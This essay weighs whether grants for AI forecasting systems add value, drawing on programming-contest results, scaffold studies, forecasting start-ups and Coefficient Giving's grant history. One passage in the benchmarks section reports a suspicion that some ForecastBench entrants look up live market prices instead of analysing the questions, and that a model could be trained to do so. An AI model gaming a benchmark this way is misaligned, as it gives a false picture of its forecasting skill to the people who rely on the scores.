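In September 2024 OpenAI entered a system called o1-ioi in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for secondary-school students. OpenAI built it by giving its general model, o1, extra reinforcement learning on programming problems and designing a procedure for choosing which solutions to submit. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the system wrote 10,000 programs for each scored part of a problem, ran them on 256 test inputs it had generated, and grouped the programs that gave identical outputs. It then ranked the groups and submitted up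 to 50 programs per problem, the same limit as for human contestants.

The system scored 213 out of 600, close to the middle of the human field. With 50 programs chosen at random, it would have scored 156 on average. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that o3, without the hand-designed procedure, had scored 396 on the same problems, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

OpenAI ran the o3 test itself after the contest, though it checked that the problems were not in the training data. It also still used a little selection, generating about 1,000 programs per problem and submitting the 50 on which o3 had done the most reasoning. But o3 had learned to do much of the checking itself. When an answer was hard to verify, it often wrote a second, slower but simpler program and compared the two outputs.

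Ratings on Codeforces, a site that hosts programming contests, show what each piece of specialised work added.

| System | Rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| With extra training on programming | 1807 |
| Also rejecting programs that fail the public examples | 2092 |
| With the full selection procedure | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

One simple filter produced more than half of the specialised system's gain. Moving to o3 then added 510 points, almost as much as all the specialised work had added to o1.

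Other developers kept using similar methods. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems with the open model gpt-oss-120b. Their procedure, like OpenAI's, generates many programs, groups them by behaviour, ranks the groups and submits from each part in turn. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) adds specialised training and tests the result on the 2025 and 2026 contests. A scaffold that OpenAI no longer needed could therefore still help people using a cheaper open model. The small trained forecasters are useful in a similar way because they mostly match large general models at a lower cost.

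### How long the leads lasted

| Field | Specialised system | What overtook it | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | BloombergGPT, 62.5 (March 2023) | GPT-4, about 79 | None, because GPT-4 came out in the same month |
| Medicine | Med-PaLM 2, 86.5% (May 2023) | GPT-4 with Medprompt, 90.2% (November 2023) | 6 months |
| Medicine | Med-PaLM 2, 86.5% (May 2023) | o1-preview with a simple prompt, 96.0% (September 2024) | 16 months |
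| Medicine | GPT-4 with Medprompt, 90.2% (November 2023) | o1-preview with a simple prompt, 96.0% (September 2024) | 10 months |
| Programming | o1-ioi, 213 points (September 2024) | o3, 396 points (February 2025) | 5 months |

In forecasting, o3 without a scaffold had probably overtaken the scaffolds of early 2024 within about fourteen months, near the top of this range. The intervals are rough because they depend on when someone ran a test and published it. For example, another general model may have passed Med-PaLM 2 before o1-preview did.

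The table also can't show how often general models overtake specialised ones. Its cases are well known because the general model won, and anyone choosing cases in hindsight will find many like them. An unbiased count would have to start with a list of specialised systems made in 2023, before anyone knew which would last.

### Scaffolds on current models

Most of these examples are old by the standards of the field, so they may understate what scaffolds do for current models. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of scaffolds in *Just a Wrapper?*, using the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which records the accuracy and cost of the same models in different scaffolds. Their data covers 18 models on benchmarks in software, web browsing and science, but not forecasting. Most of the benchmarks have both a scaffold designed for them and HAL's general one.

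They first fitted a regression that predicts accuracy from price and benchmark:

ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)) = a + b × ln(price) + benchmark effect

The initial regression accounted for 52% of the variation in results. Adding a separate effect for each scaffold explained more of the remaining variation than adding one for each model. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold made the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so a 100-fold reduction equals roughly two years of progress.

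That figure depends heavily on the baseline, as they acknowledge. HAL's general scaffold does badly on some tasks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 34% with it and 68% with SWE-agent, a scaffold for software engineering, while GPT-5 scored 12% with HAL's scaffold and 46% with SWE-agent. Almost any competent specialised scaffold would look valuable compared with a baseline this weak. The specialised scaffolds may also be tuned to their own benchmarks.

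The gains also varied from model to model. On a benchmark of scientific programming, the specialised scaffold consistently made models cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, which tests general assistants, a specialised scaffold helped some models and hurt others, and any two models had only a 58% chance of ranking in the same order under both scaffolds. Bridgewater's forecaster similarly scored worse with GPT-5 than with o3.

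Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to stay important or become more so, but they have no data over time. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compiles results that suggest scaffolds matter less for newer models. On a set of real software problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. Gaps tend to shrink as scores approach 100%, but the newer models' range is still less than a third as wide as the older model's on the log-odds scale that Gundlach and colleagues use. It may be narrower partly because the newer models ran in only three scaffolds and the older one in at least six. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in a scaffold of about 100 lines of code, less than a percentage point below its score in a far more elaborate one.

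In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a controlled test from October 2026, three open models each attempted 642 programming tasks in three scaffolds. The scaffold again had little effect on accuracy. The choice of task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. Accuracy barely changed between scaffolds for two of the models, but the third lost 6 to 8 points in one scaffold. Token use varied more, with one model using twice as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

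Studies that pool many results are less clear. In *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), the typical gap between the best and worst scaffold for the same model was 15.6 points, compared with 12.0 points between the best and worst model in the same scaffold. Different teams built these systems with different amounts of effort, so the gaps don't isolate the effect of the scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found no clear answer on whether models or scaffolds cause more of the overall variation, but it found that scaffolds probably have more influence than models on which tasks get solved. If this also holds for forecasting, combining forecasts from different scaffolds could help even when no single scaffold is better than the rest.

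In programming, an elaborate scaffold now seems to make a strong model little more accurate than a simple, competent scaffold does. This fits the suspicion that basic adaptive search accounts for part of the nine-month lead in forecasting.

### Where specialised work lasts

Specialised systems should be much harder to overtake in protein structure and weather prediction than in the fields in the table, because training on more text gives a language model very little of the information these systems learn from. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which won the main blind contest in protein structure prediction in 2020, predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind designed its network around the geometry of molecules and trained it on structures measured in laboratories. AI weather models learn from decades of gridded records of temperature, wind and pressure.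 A general model can still use these specialised systems as tools.

Some specialised systems may stay ahead of general models because they have private or non-text data, a special architecture, or a precise training signal. The cases suggest that a precise signal does little to preserve a lead. Programming has an extremely precise signal, because a program either passes its tests or fails, yet o1-ioi stayed ahead for only five months. OpenAI could use the same kind of signal to train its next general model.

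Private data may help less than its owners expect. Bloomberg had collected financial documents for forty years, but its own news and analysis made up only 0.7% of BloombergGPT's training text. Web pages it had selected made up 42%, and other companies could collect most of those pages too.

In medicine, specialised training may have become more useful since 2024. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared seven medical language models with the general models they were built from. With three examples in the prompt, the medical version was better in 12.1% of comparisons and worse in 38.2%. *Medmarks* (2026) tested six newer medical models and found gains over their base models on most datasets. These studies used different models and tests, so they don't establish a trend. But the newer result suggests that specialised training can still improve a recent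 general model, though the next general model may outperform the specialised one.

Specialised medical products may also have an advantage. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), doctors who didn't know which system had written each answer preferred OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians, to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. They rated its answers more accurate and better sourced. However, the questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, and an earlier study that took its questions from a business version of ChatGPT found that general tools did better. The choice of questions may therefore have decided both results.

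Forecasting world events is more like answering medical exam questions or programming than predicting protein structure. Its main input is public news, which is also available to general models, and forecasters use ordinary language models. The training signal is precise but slow, though training on questions made from old news avoids most of the wait. Outcomes for forecasts made several years ahead are scarce for specialised and general developers alike.

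Forecasting differs from medical exams in one way that favours dedicated work. A forecaster always needs recent news, whereas an exam mostly tests settled knowledge that a model can learn in training. However, general products now search for news too. A specialised forecaster's lead would be more secure if it used records that no general model can read, such as a shipping company's bookings or a hospital's admissions, but the owners of those records already have a reason to pay for such a forecaster.

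## Who would build it without grants

Companies paid for BloombergGPT, Med-PaLM 2 and o1-ioi themselves. Companies are now paying for AI forecasters too, and hobbyists build others for prize money or fun. A grant for another scaffold would therefore probably bring it forward by only a few months. Some other forecasting work has no obvious buyer, and a grant could make more difference there.

### Who builds forecasters now

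An investment firm can profit from a better forecast without selling it. Bridgewater built its forecaster in its AIA Labs unit. The firm has also repeatedly sponsored forecasting contests on Metaculus, apparently in part to find recruits. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that big hedge funds keep trying to hire superforecasters. He also suspects that Jane Street, a trading firm, wants its new data centre for similar work, though he has no details.

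Start-ups have more varied plans. Lightning Rod sells its training method, and Mantic has built a public record in Metaculus tournaments. FutureSearch sells forecasts and says it also trades on them. It told Astral Codex Ten that it was beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, which balances bets on rising and falling shares to cancel out general market movements. Preseen says it turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi.

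The companies reported both profit figures themselves. Alexander believes them but says that the stock-market return could be luck. A founder would also have had less reason to mention a bot at a conference if it had lost its first $35. Even if the figures are wrong, they can affect what a grant achieves, because investors and programmers who believe such profits are possible will keep funding and building forecasters without one.

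The profits may not last, at least on prediction markets. Preseen's founder told Alexander that he couldn't repeat the feat because his AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi, and rivals with similar AIs had started to compete for the rest. The stock market is far larger, so it can support more of this work. Both markets reward forecasts about events that have a price and resolve soon.

AI companies can compete in forecasting very cheaply. Bastani and colleagues reported that xAI's January entry on ForecastBench needed little beyond Grok's standard tools and simple averaging. Google DeepMind's entry, green-tree, was for a time the only one ahead of superforecasters on the benchmark's preliminary leaderboard, which scores questions about data series soon after submission. By July 2026, 17 entries were ahead, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The top three came from Torchcast,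 which combines models it trained itself with ones anyone can buy. These early rankings can change, and one team can submit several entries, but the rankings suggest that competitors catch up with a good forecaster within months.

Hobbyists have done well in Metaculus's bot tournaments, which is further evidence that scaffolds don't need grants. If someone else would have built an equivalent scaffold three months later, the grant adds only those three months of benefit, which is an eighth of the total even for a scaffold that keeps its full advantage for two years.

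### What philanthropy has paid for

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is probably the largest philanthropic funder in this field. Most of the money in its published forecasting grants went to organisations that began with human forecasters. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* describes two grants worth $10.08 million over three years, announced in February 2025. Metaculus received $11.25 million in three grants for its platform and $632,400 for tournaments, according to Open Philanthropy's grants database.

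Grants specifically for AI forecasters were much smaller. FutureSearch received $606,600 to test how well language models forecast geopolitical events, according to Open Philanthropy's *FutureSearch Benchmark for Language Model Forecasting*. It received another $356,000 to automate question writing, according to Good Ventures, the foundation that has supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money. The Forecasting Research Institute received $100,000 for a benchmark built with Jacob Steinhardt's lab, according to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute Forecasting Benchmark*.

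These three grants come to about $1.06 million, less than 5% of the $23 million listed here. The true share is higher, because the institute's general support helps pay for ForecastBench and Metaculus's platform hosts the bot tournaments. Grant titles can also make the share look too high. A $150,000 grant to the institute for an "AI Forecasting Project" brought together people who disagreed about AI, so it paid for forecasts about AI rather than by AI.

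FutureSearch can charge customers for forecasts or trade on them, but grants paid for a benchmark and research that it had to make freely available. Coefficient Giving and the Foresight Institute funded the Metaculus synthesis that contains the nine-month estimate. A company selling scaffolds could have published such an estimate, but readers would have had less reason to trust it.

Coefficient Giving then planned a much larger programme. Its *Request for Proposals* offered $8 million to $10 million for AI forecasting and "sound reasoning", with typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million lasting six months to two years. The funder expected to support more forecasting projects than reasoning projects. Applications closed in early February 2026. On 25 February the funder announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer of the proposals than planned.

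The fund became inactive on 30 March, but Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, including one for AI. A separate rolling call still covers AI for epistemics and forecasting, according to *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a notice from the University of Washington research centre CSDE. That call pays for fellowships, courses and conferences, so it is more likely to train people than to produce a dataset.

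Other donors may replace some of the lost money. EA Funds, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, is launching a Transformative AI Fund that will focus mainly on AI safety and governance but also lists forecasting among the fields it will support. EA Funds expects a lot of philanthropic money to arrive soon and worries that there won't be enough organisations to use it. If that is right, a grant may take the place of money another donor would have given, even where no company would have paid.

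### The dispute over forecasting grants

In *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* (2026), a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold estimates that effective altruist donors have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. For that much money, the author expects results as visible as the roughly 200,000 lives saved by a malaria charity, and sees none. The author compares forecasting to cryptocurrency because enthusiasts of both look for problems their tool might solve. The author also argues that investors would have funded forecasting platforms without grants, since Kalshi and Polymarket have each raised billions of dollars.

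The $100 million is a rough total, and some of its parts are in doubt. The author lists the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, as having received millions, but the Centre denied this and said most of its income came from clients.

In a comment on *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive declared the obvious conflict of interest and argued that the institute's benefits, like those of think tanks and the statistics website Our World in Data, are spread out and hard to measure. The chief executive said that the institute has advised senior US national security officials and that its research has informed AI companies' safety policies, but that most of the details are confidential. The institute shares more of them with its funders, which may justify their confidence, but outsiders can't check whether a forecast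 changed a decision or whether the change was an improvement.

The chief executive also conceded that experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI progress, and that the effect of forecasting research had fallen far short of his hopes. He was uncertain whether it would have enough impact in future.

Much of this argument concerns human forecasting. The author complains that people spend thousands of person-years on a game-like hobby, and defenders answer that forecasting contests identify talented people. Neither point is much help to a funder evaluating a bot. The cost of human forecasts is also a poor guide to the cost of a bot's, because a team of superforecasters can take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars for a question that FutureSearch answered in five minutes for $8.

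The claim that markets would pay anyway applies more strongly to AI forecasters than to the platforms the author had in mind, since trading firms, start-ups and AI companies are all building such forecasters. In the comments, the author also argued that AI systems good enough to make forecasting useful will be good enough to build the forecasting tools, so donors can wait. This is close to Finnveden's advice to delay some projects until models improve. It seems right for most software, but it doesn't apply to records that somebody has to collect at the time.

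The lack of proven effects on decisions is a problem for AI forecasting too. A grantmaker at Founders Pledge, which has funded forecasting projects, doubted that any important institution would act differently on a forecast of 65% than on one of 63%. In fall 2025, the best scaffolds beat plain models by the equivalent of raising the probability given to the correct answer from 60% to between 63% and 67%. A trader making thousands of bets can profit from a gap of that size, but a minister making one decision may not notice it. Asking a useful question probably matters more for the minister than the added accuracy.

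### Benchmarks and historical models

A company that pays for an open benchmark or question set gets only a small part of the benefit, because its competitors can use it too. ForecastBench's human baseline shows signs of neglect. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced in 2026 that AI had reached parity with superforecasters, the human scores still dated from 2024. Many companies would like to claim to have beaten superforecasters, but apparently none had paid for a new round of human forecasts.

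Companies that sell forecasts need to prove publicly that their forecasts are good, so one of them might sponsor a contest if no charity did. Resolved questions are also becoming plentiful because prediction markets produce them as a by-product, and several of the trained models learned from Polymarket's. Without grants, it would be harder to replace the paid human forecasters and a scoring organization that doesn't sell forecasts itself.

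The models with strict historical cutoffs that Forethought recommends look more neglected because few ordinary customers would want one, though trading firms have a use for them. A fund that backtests a strategy with a model trained on data about the 2020 stock-market crash will overestimate the strategy's profits, and a large fund could afford to train a model without that data.

But a trading firm would probably keep such a model private, so a grant would add most by paying for a public version, with documents that let outsiders check the cutoff. Before making the grant, a funder should ask AI companies and finance researchers what they already have, because releasing an unused private model might cost less than training a new one.

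### Questions about distant events

Prediction markets give traders little reason to correct errors in long-range forecasts. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening within ten years, but the market puts it at 10%. A trader can pay 90 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the event doesn't happen. It pays 99 cents on average, a return of about 1% a year. Unless the exchange pays interest on the stake, a savings account would usually pay more, so the wrong price can persist.

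AI forecasters already answer such questions. On whether the rate of colds will be halved by 2040, FutureSearch gave 7% and Preseen 8.8%, while a human superforecaster gave Astral Codex Ten a range of 5% to 10%. This agreement is reassuring, but it is weak evidence of accuracy because all three may have relied on similar facts and assumptions. Alexander also asked about a cryptographically verified US–China treaty to slow AI development. FutureSearch gave 1% and Preseen 2.2%. Alexander, whose allies are working for such a treaty, decided that the question was probably outside the range where AI forecasters are reliable.

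He may be right, but nobody can tell without a record of long-range forecasts and outcomes. Starting one is cheap, since forecasts on 1,000 questions at $8 each would cost $8,000 per system. It is harder to write questions that will still make sense in ten years and to keep an organisation running that can resolve them. General models will answer long-range questions with or without grants, but nobody in 2036 will be able to collect the forecasts that a 2026 system would have made.

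### Organisations, the public and governments

Companies also want forecasts about themselves, such as whether a product will ship on time. Prediction markets inside companies have often failed because they were expensive and socially awkward, and the questions were hard to write. Public benchmarks don't show much about how well AI would answer these internal questions, since they use public questions and evidence. But software firms still have a strong incentive to sell forecasting tools to companies, because a company that plans better keeps the benefit. A donor could usefully fund an independent test on several organisations' private records, which no single customer has much reason to share.

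Public access is a less convincing reason for a grant, because anyone can use a general model, which is perhaps six to nine months behind the specialised systems, and the code for nostreambot is free. Start-ups may keep their best systems for customers, and trading firms have a motive to hide their best forecasts, but traders' bets reveal part of what they know by moving public prices. Some questions have no market, though an organisation could publish forecasts on many of those for a few dollars each.

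Governments may be slower to benefit. Many officials have no profit-and-loss account where ignoring a good forecast would show up. Alexander is pessimistic about politics because people already repeat false claims that they could quickly check with an AI. Officials also need more than accuracy. Coefficient Giving points out that most people wouldn't know what to do if a candidate's chance of winning rose from 45% to 60%. A forecast of emissions with and without a carbon tax is more useful, but nobody can fully score it because only one of the two policies will happen.

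Still, some governments are already interested. The Swift Centre said it was advising a British minister's team on a central policy, and the Forecasting Research Institute said that senior US national security officials had taken an interest in ForecastBench's projections. Forethought expects a strong track record to help adoption. Consultants and software companies can also sell to governments, so a general campaign to promote AI forecasting may add little. A grant is more likely to matter if it places someone in a department that makes important decisions and has no budget for outside forecasts.

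### Can a benchmark direct AI companies' work?

A benchmark could have a far larger effect than any scaffold if it led AI companies to train their general models to forecast better. In a call for proposals, Coefficient Giving hoped that tests of sound reasoning, such as whether a model flatters its users, could start "a race to the top among AI developers". It wanted the results on public websites that are updated with each new model. The same reasoning could apply to forecasting, but Coefficient Giving's hope is not evidence that such a race happens.

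There is only weak public evidence about who would do this work without grants. xAI and Google DeepMind entered ForecastBench, so someone at each company cares about the result. But a small team could have set up xAI's entry without changing how the company trains its models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 forecast no better than o3 had eight months earlier, which would be surprising if the company had made forecasting a priority. Cassi improved its research pipeline between January and July 2026, but it is a forecasting company and would presumably have done that anyway.

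Benchmarks can also encourage work that doesn't improve forecasting. Good Judgment suspects that some ForecastBench entrants look up live market prices when they submit, instead of analysing the questions. An AI company seeking a high score could train its model to do the same, but this wouldn't help users whose questions have no market.

Coefficient Giving considered whether its grants might speed up dangerous AI capabilities by encouraging companies to compete on benchmarks. It judged the risk small, partly because the sums were modest, but that may also mean they are too small to improve forecasting much by this route. Still, a benchmark might direct some training towards forecasting without making models more capable overall, so the grants could help forecasting while adding little risk.

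So far, ForecastBench seems to record progress more than it directs it. There would be better evidence of its influence if companies started reporting forecasting scores when they release models, as they do for mathematics and programming, or if forecasting accuracy started to rise faster than the ECI predicts. Former employees could also say whether anyone used the scores to decide what to train on.

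### A worked example

Coefficient Giving's main criteria for assessing proposals in 2026 were the chance of success and the impact on important decisions if the project succeeded. Neither criterion covers what would have happened without the grant. The funder did set a higher bar for companies and ask applicants how their approach differed from existing work, but somebody else might still have paid for an original project.

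The $100,000 grant to the Forecasting Research Institute probably helped create ForecastBench, which the institute launched in September 2024. Without the grant, the institute might have used other money, as Open Philanthropy had supported it since December 2022 and later gave it a hundred times as much. Someone else might also have built a similar benchmark. Metaculus had started live bot tournaments that summer, though without ForecastBench's superforecasters or its large set of automatic questions.

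Suppose that a benchmark which succeeds in directing AI companies' work raises the monthly gain of plain models from 1 point to 1.05. If an equivalent benchmark would have appeared D months later, models gain an extra 0.05 points a month until then and keep that lead afterwards. Over 24 months, the total in point-months is

0.05 × D × (24 − D/2)

The probabilities below are guesses, chosen to show the method.

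| What would have happened without the grant | Probability | Point-months gained |
|---|---|---|
| The institute builds the benchmark on time with other money | 50% | 0 |
| Another group builds an equivalent a year later | 40% | 10.8 |
| Nobody builds an equivalent within two years | 10% | 14.4 |

The average gain is about 5.8 point-months. If the benchmark has only a 20% chance of influencing AI companies at all, the expected gain falls to about 1.2 point-months, at a cost of roughly $87,000 each.

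For comparison, take a $500,000 grant for a scaffold that starts with an 8-point gain, which halves every nine months. Suppose there is a 60% chance that someone else would have built an equivalent three months later, a 30% chance that they would have done so a year later, and a 10% chance that it would have taken two years or more. The expected gain from the grant is about 40 point-months, or roughly $12,000 per point-month. Per user, the scaffold is about seven times better value.

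But the scaffold helps only its users, whereas a better general model helps everyone who asks it for a forecast. On these numbers, the benchmark is the better grant if it improves more than seven times as many equally important forecasts as the scaffold. This seems likely because general models have so many more users. However, the result is less secure because ForecastBench also needs money to keep running. If two years of upkeep cost another $400,000, the benchmark would have to improve 35 times as many forecasts. If the chance of influencing AI companies were also 2% instead of 20%, it would have to improve 350 times as many.

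If the benchmark doesn't influence training, its value comes entirely from what people learn from the scores. That could still justify a $100,000 grant, for example if the results stopped a government from buying a bad forecaster. If the institute would have built ForecastBench anyway, the grant freed $100,000 for its next most useful project, so the funder should assess that project instead.

Coefficient Giving could replace some of these guesses with data. It cut back its programme after applications had closed, so it has a list of projects it rejected but might have funded under the original budget. In 2027 and 2028, it could check which of them exist, who paid for them, and how late they were. The rejected projects would probably be weaker on average than the funded ones, so the comparison would be imperfect, but it would be the first direct measurement of how long the field takes to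 build something without a grant. Coefficient Giving's staff already make probabilistic forecasts about the grants they approve, and they could do the same for the ones they turn down.
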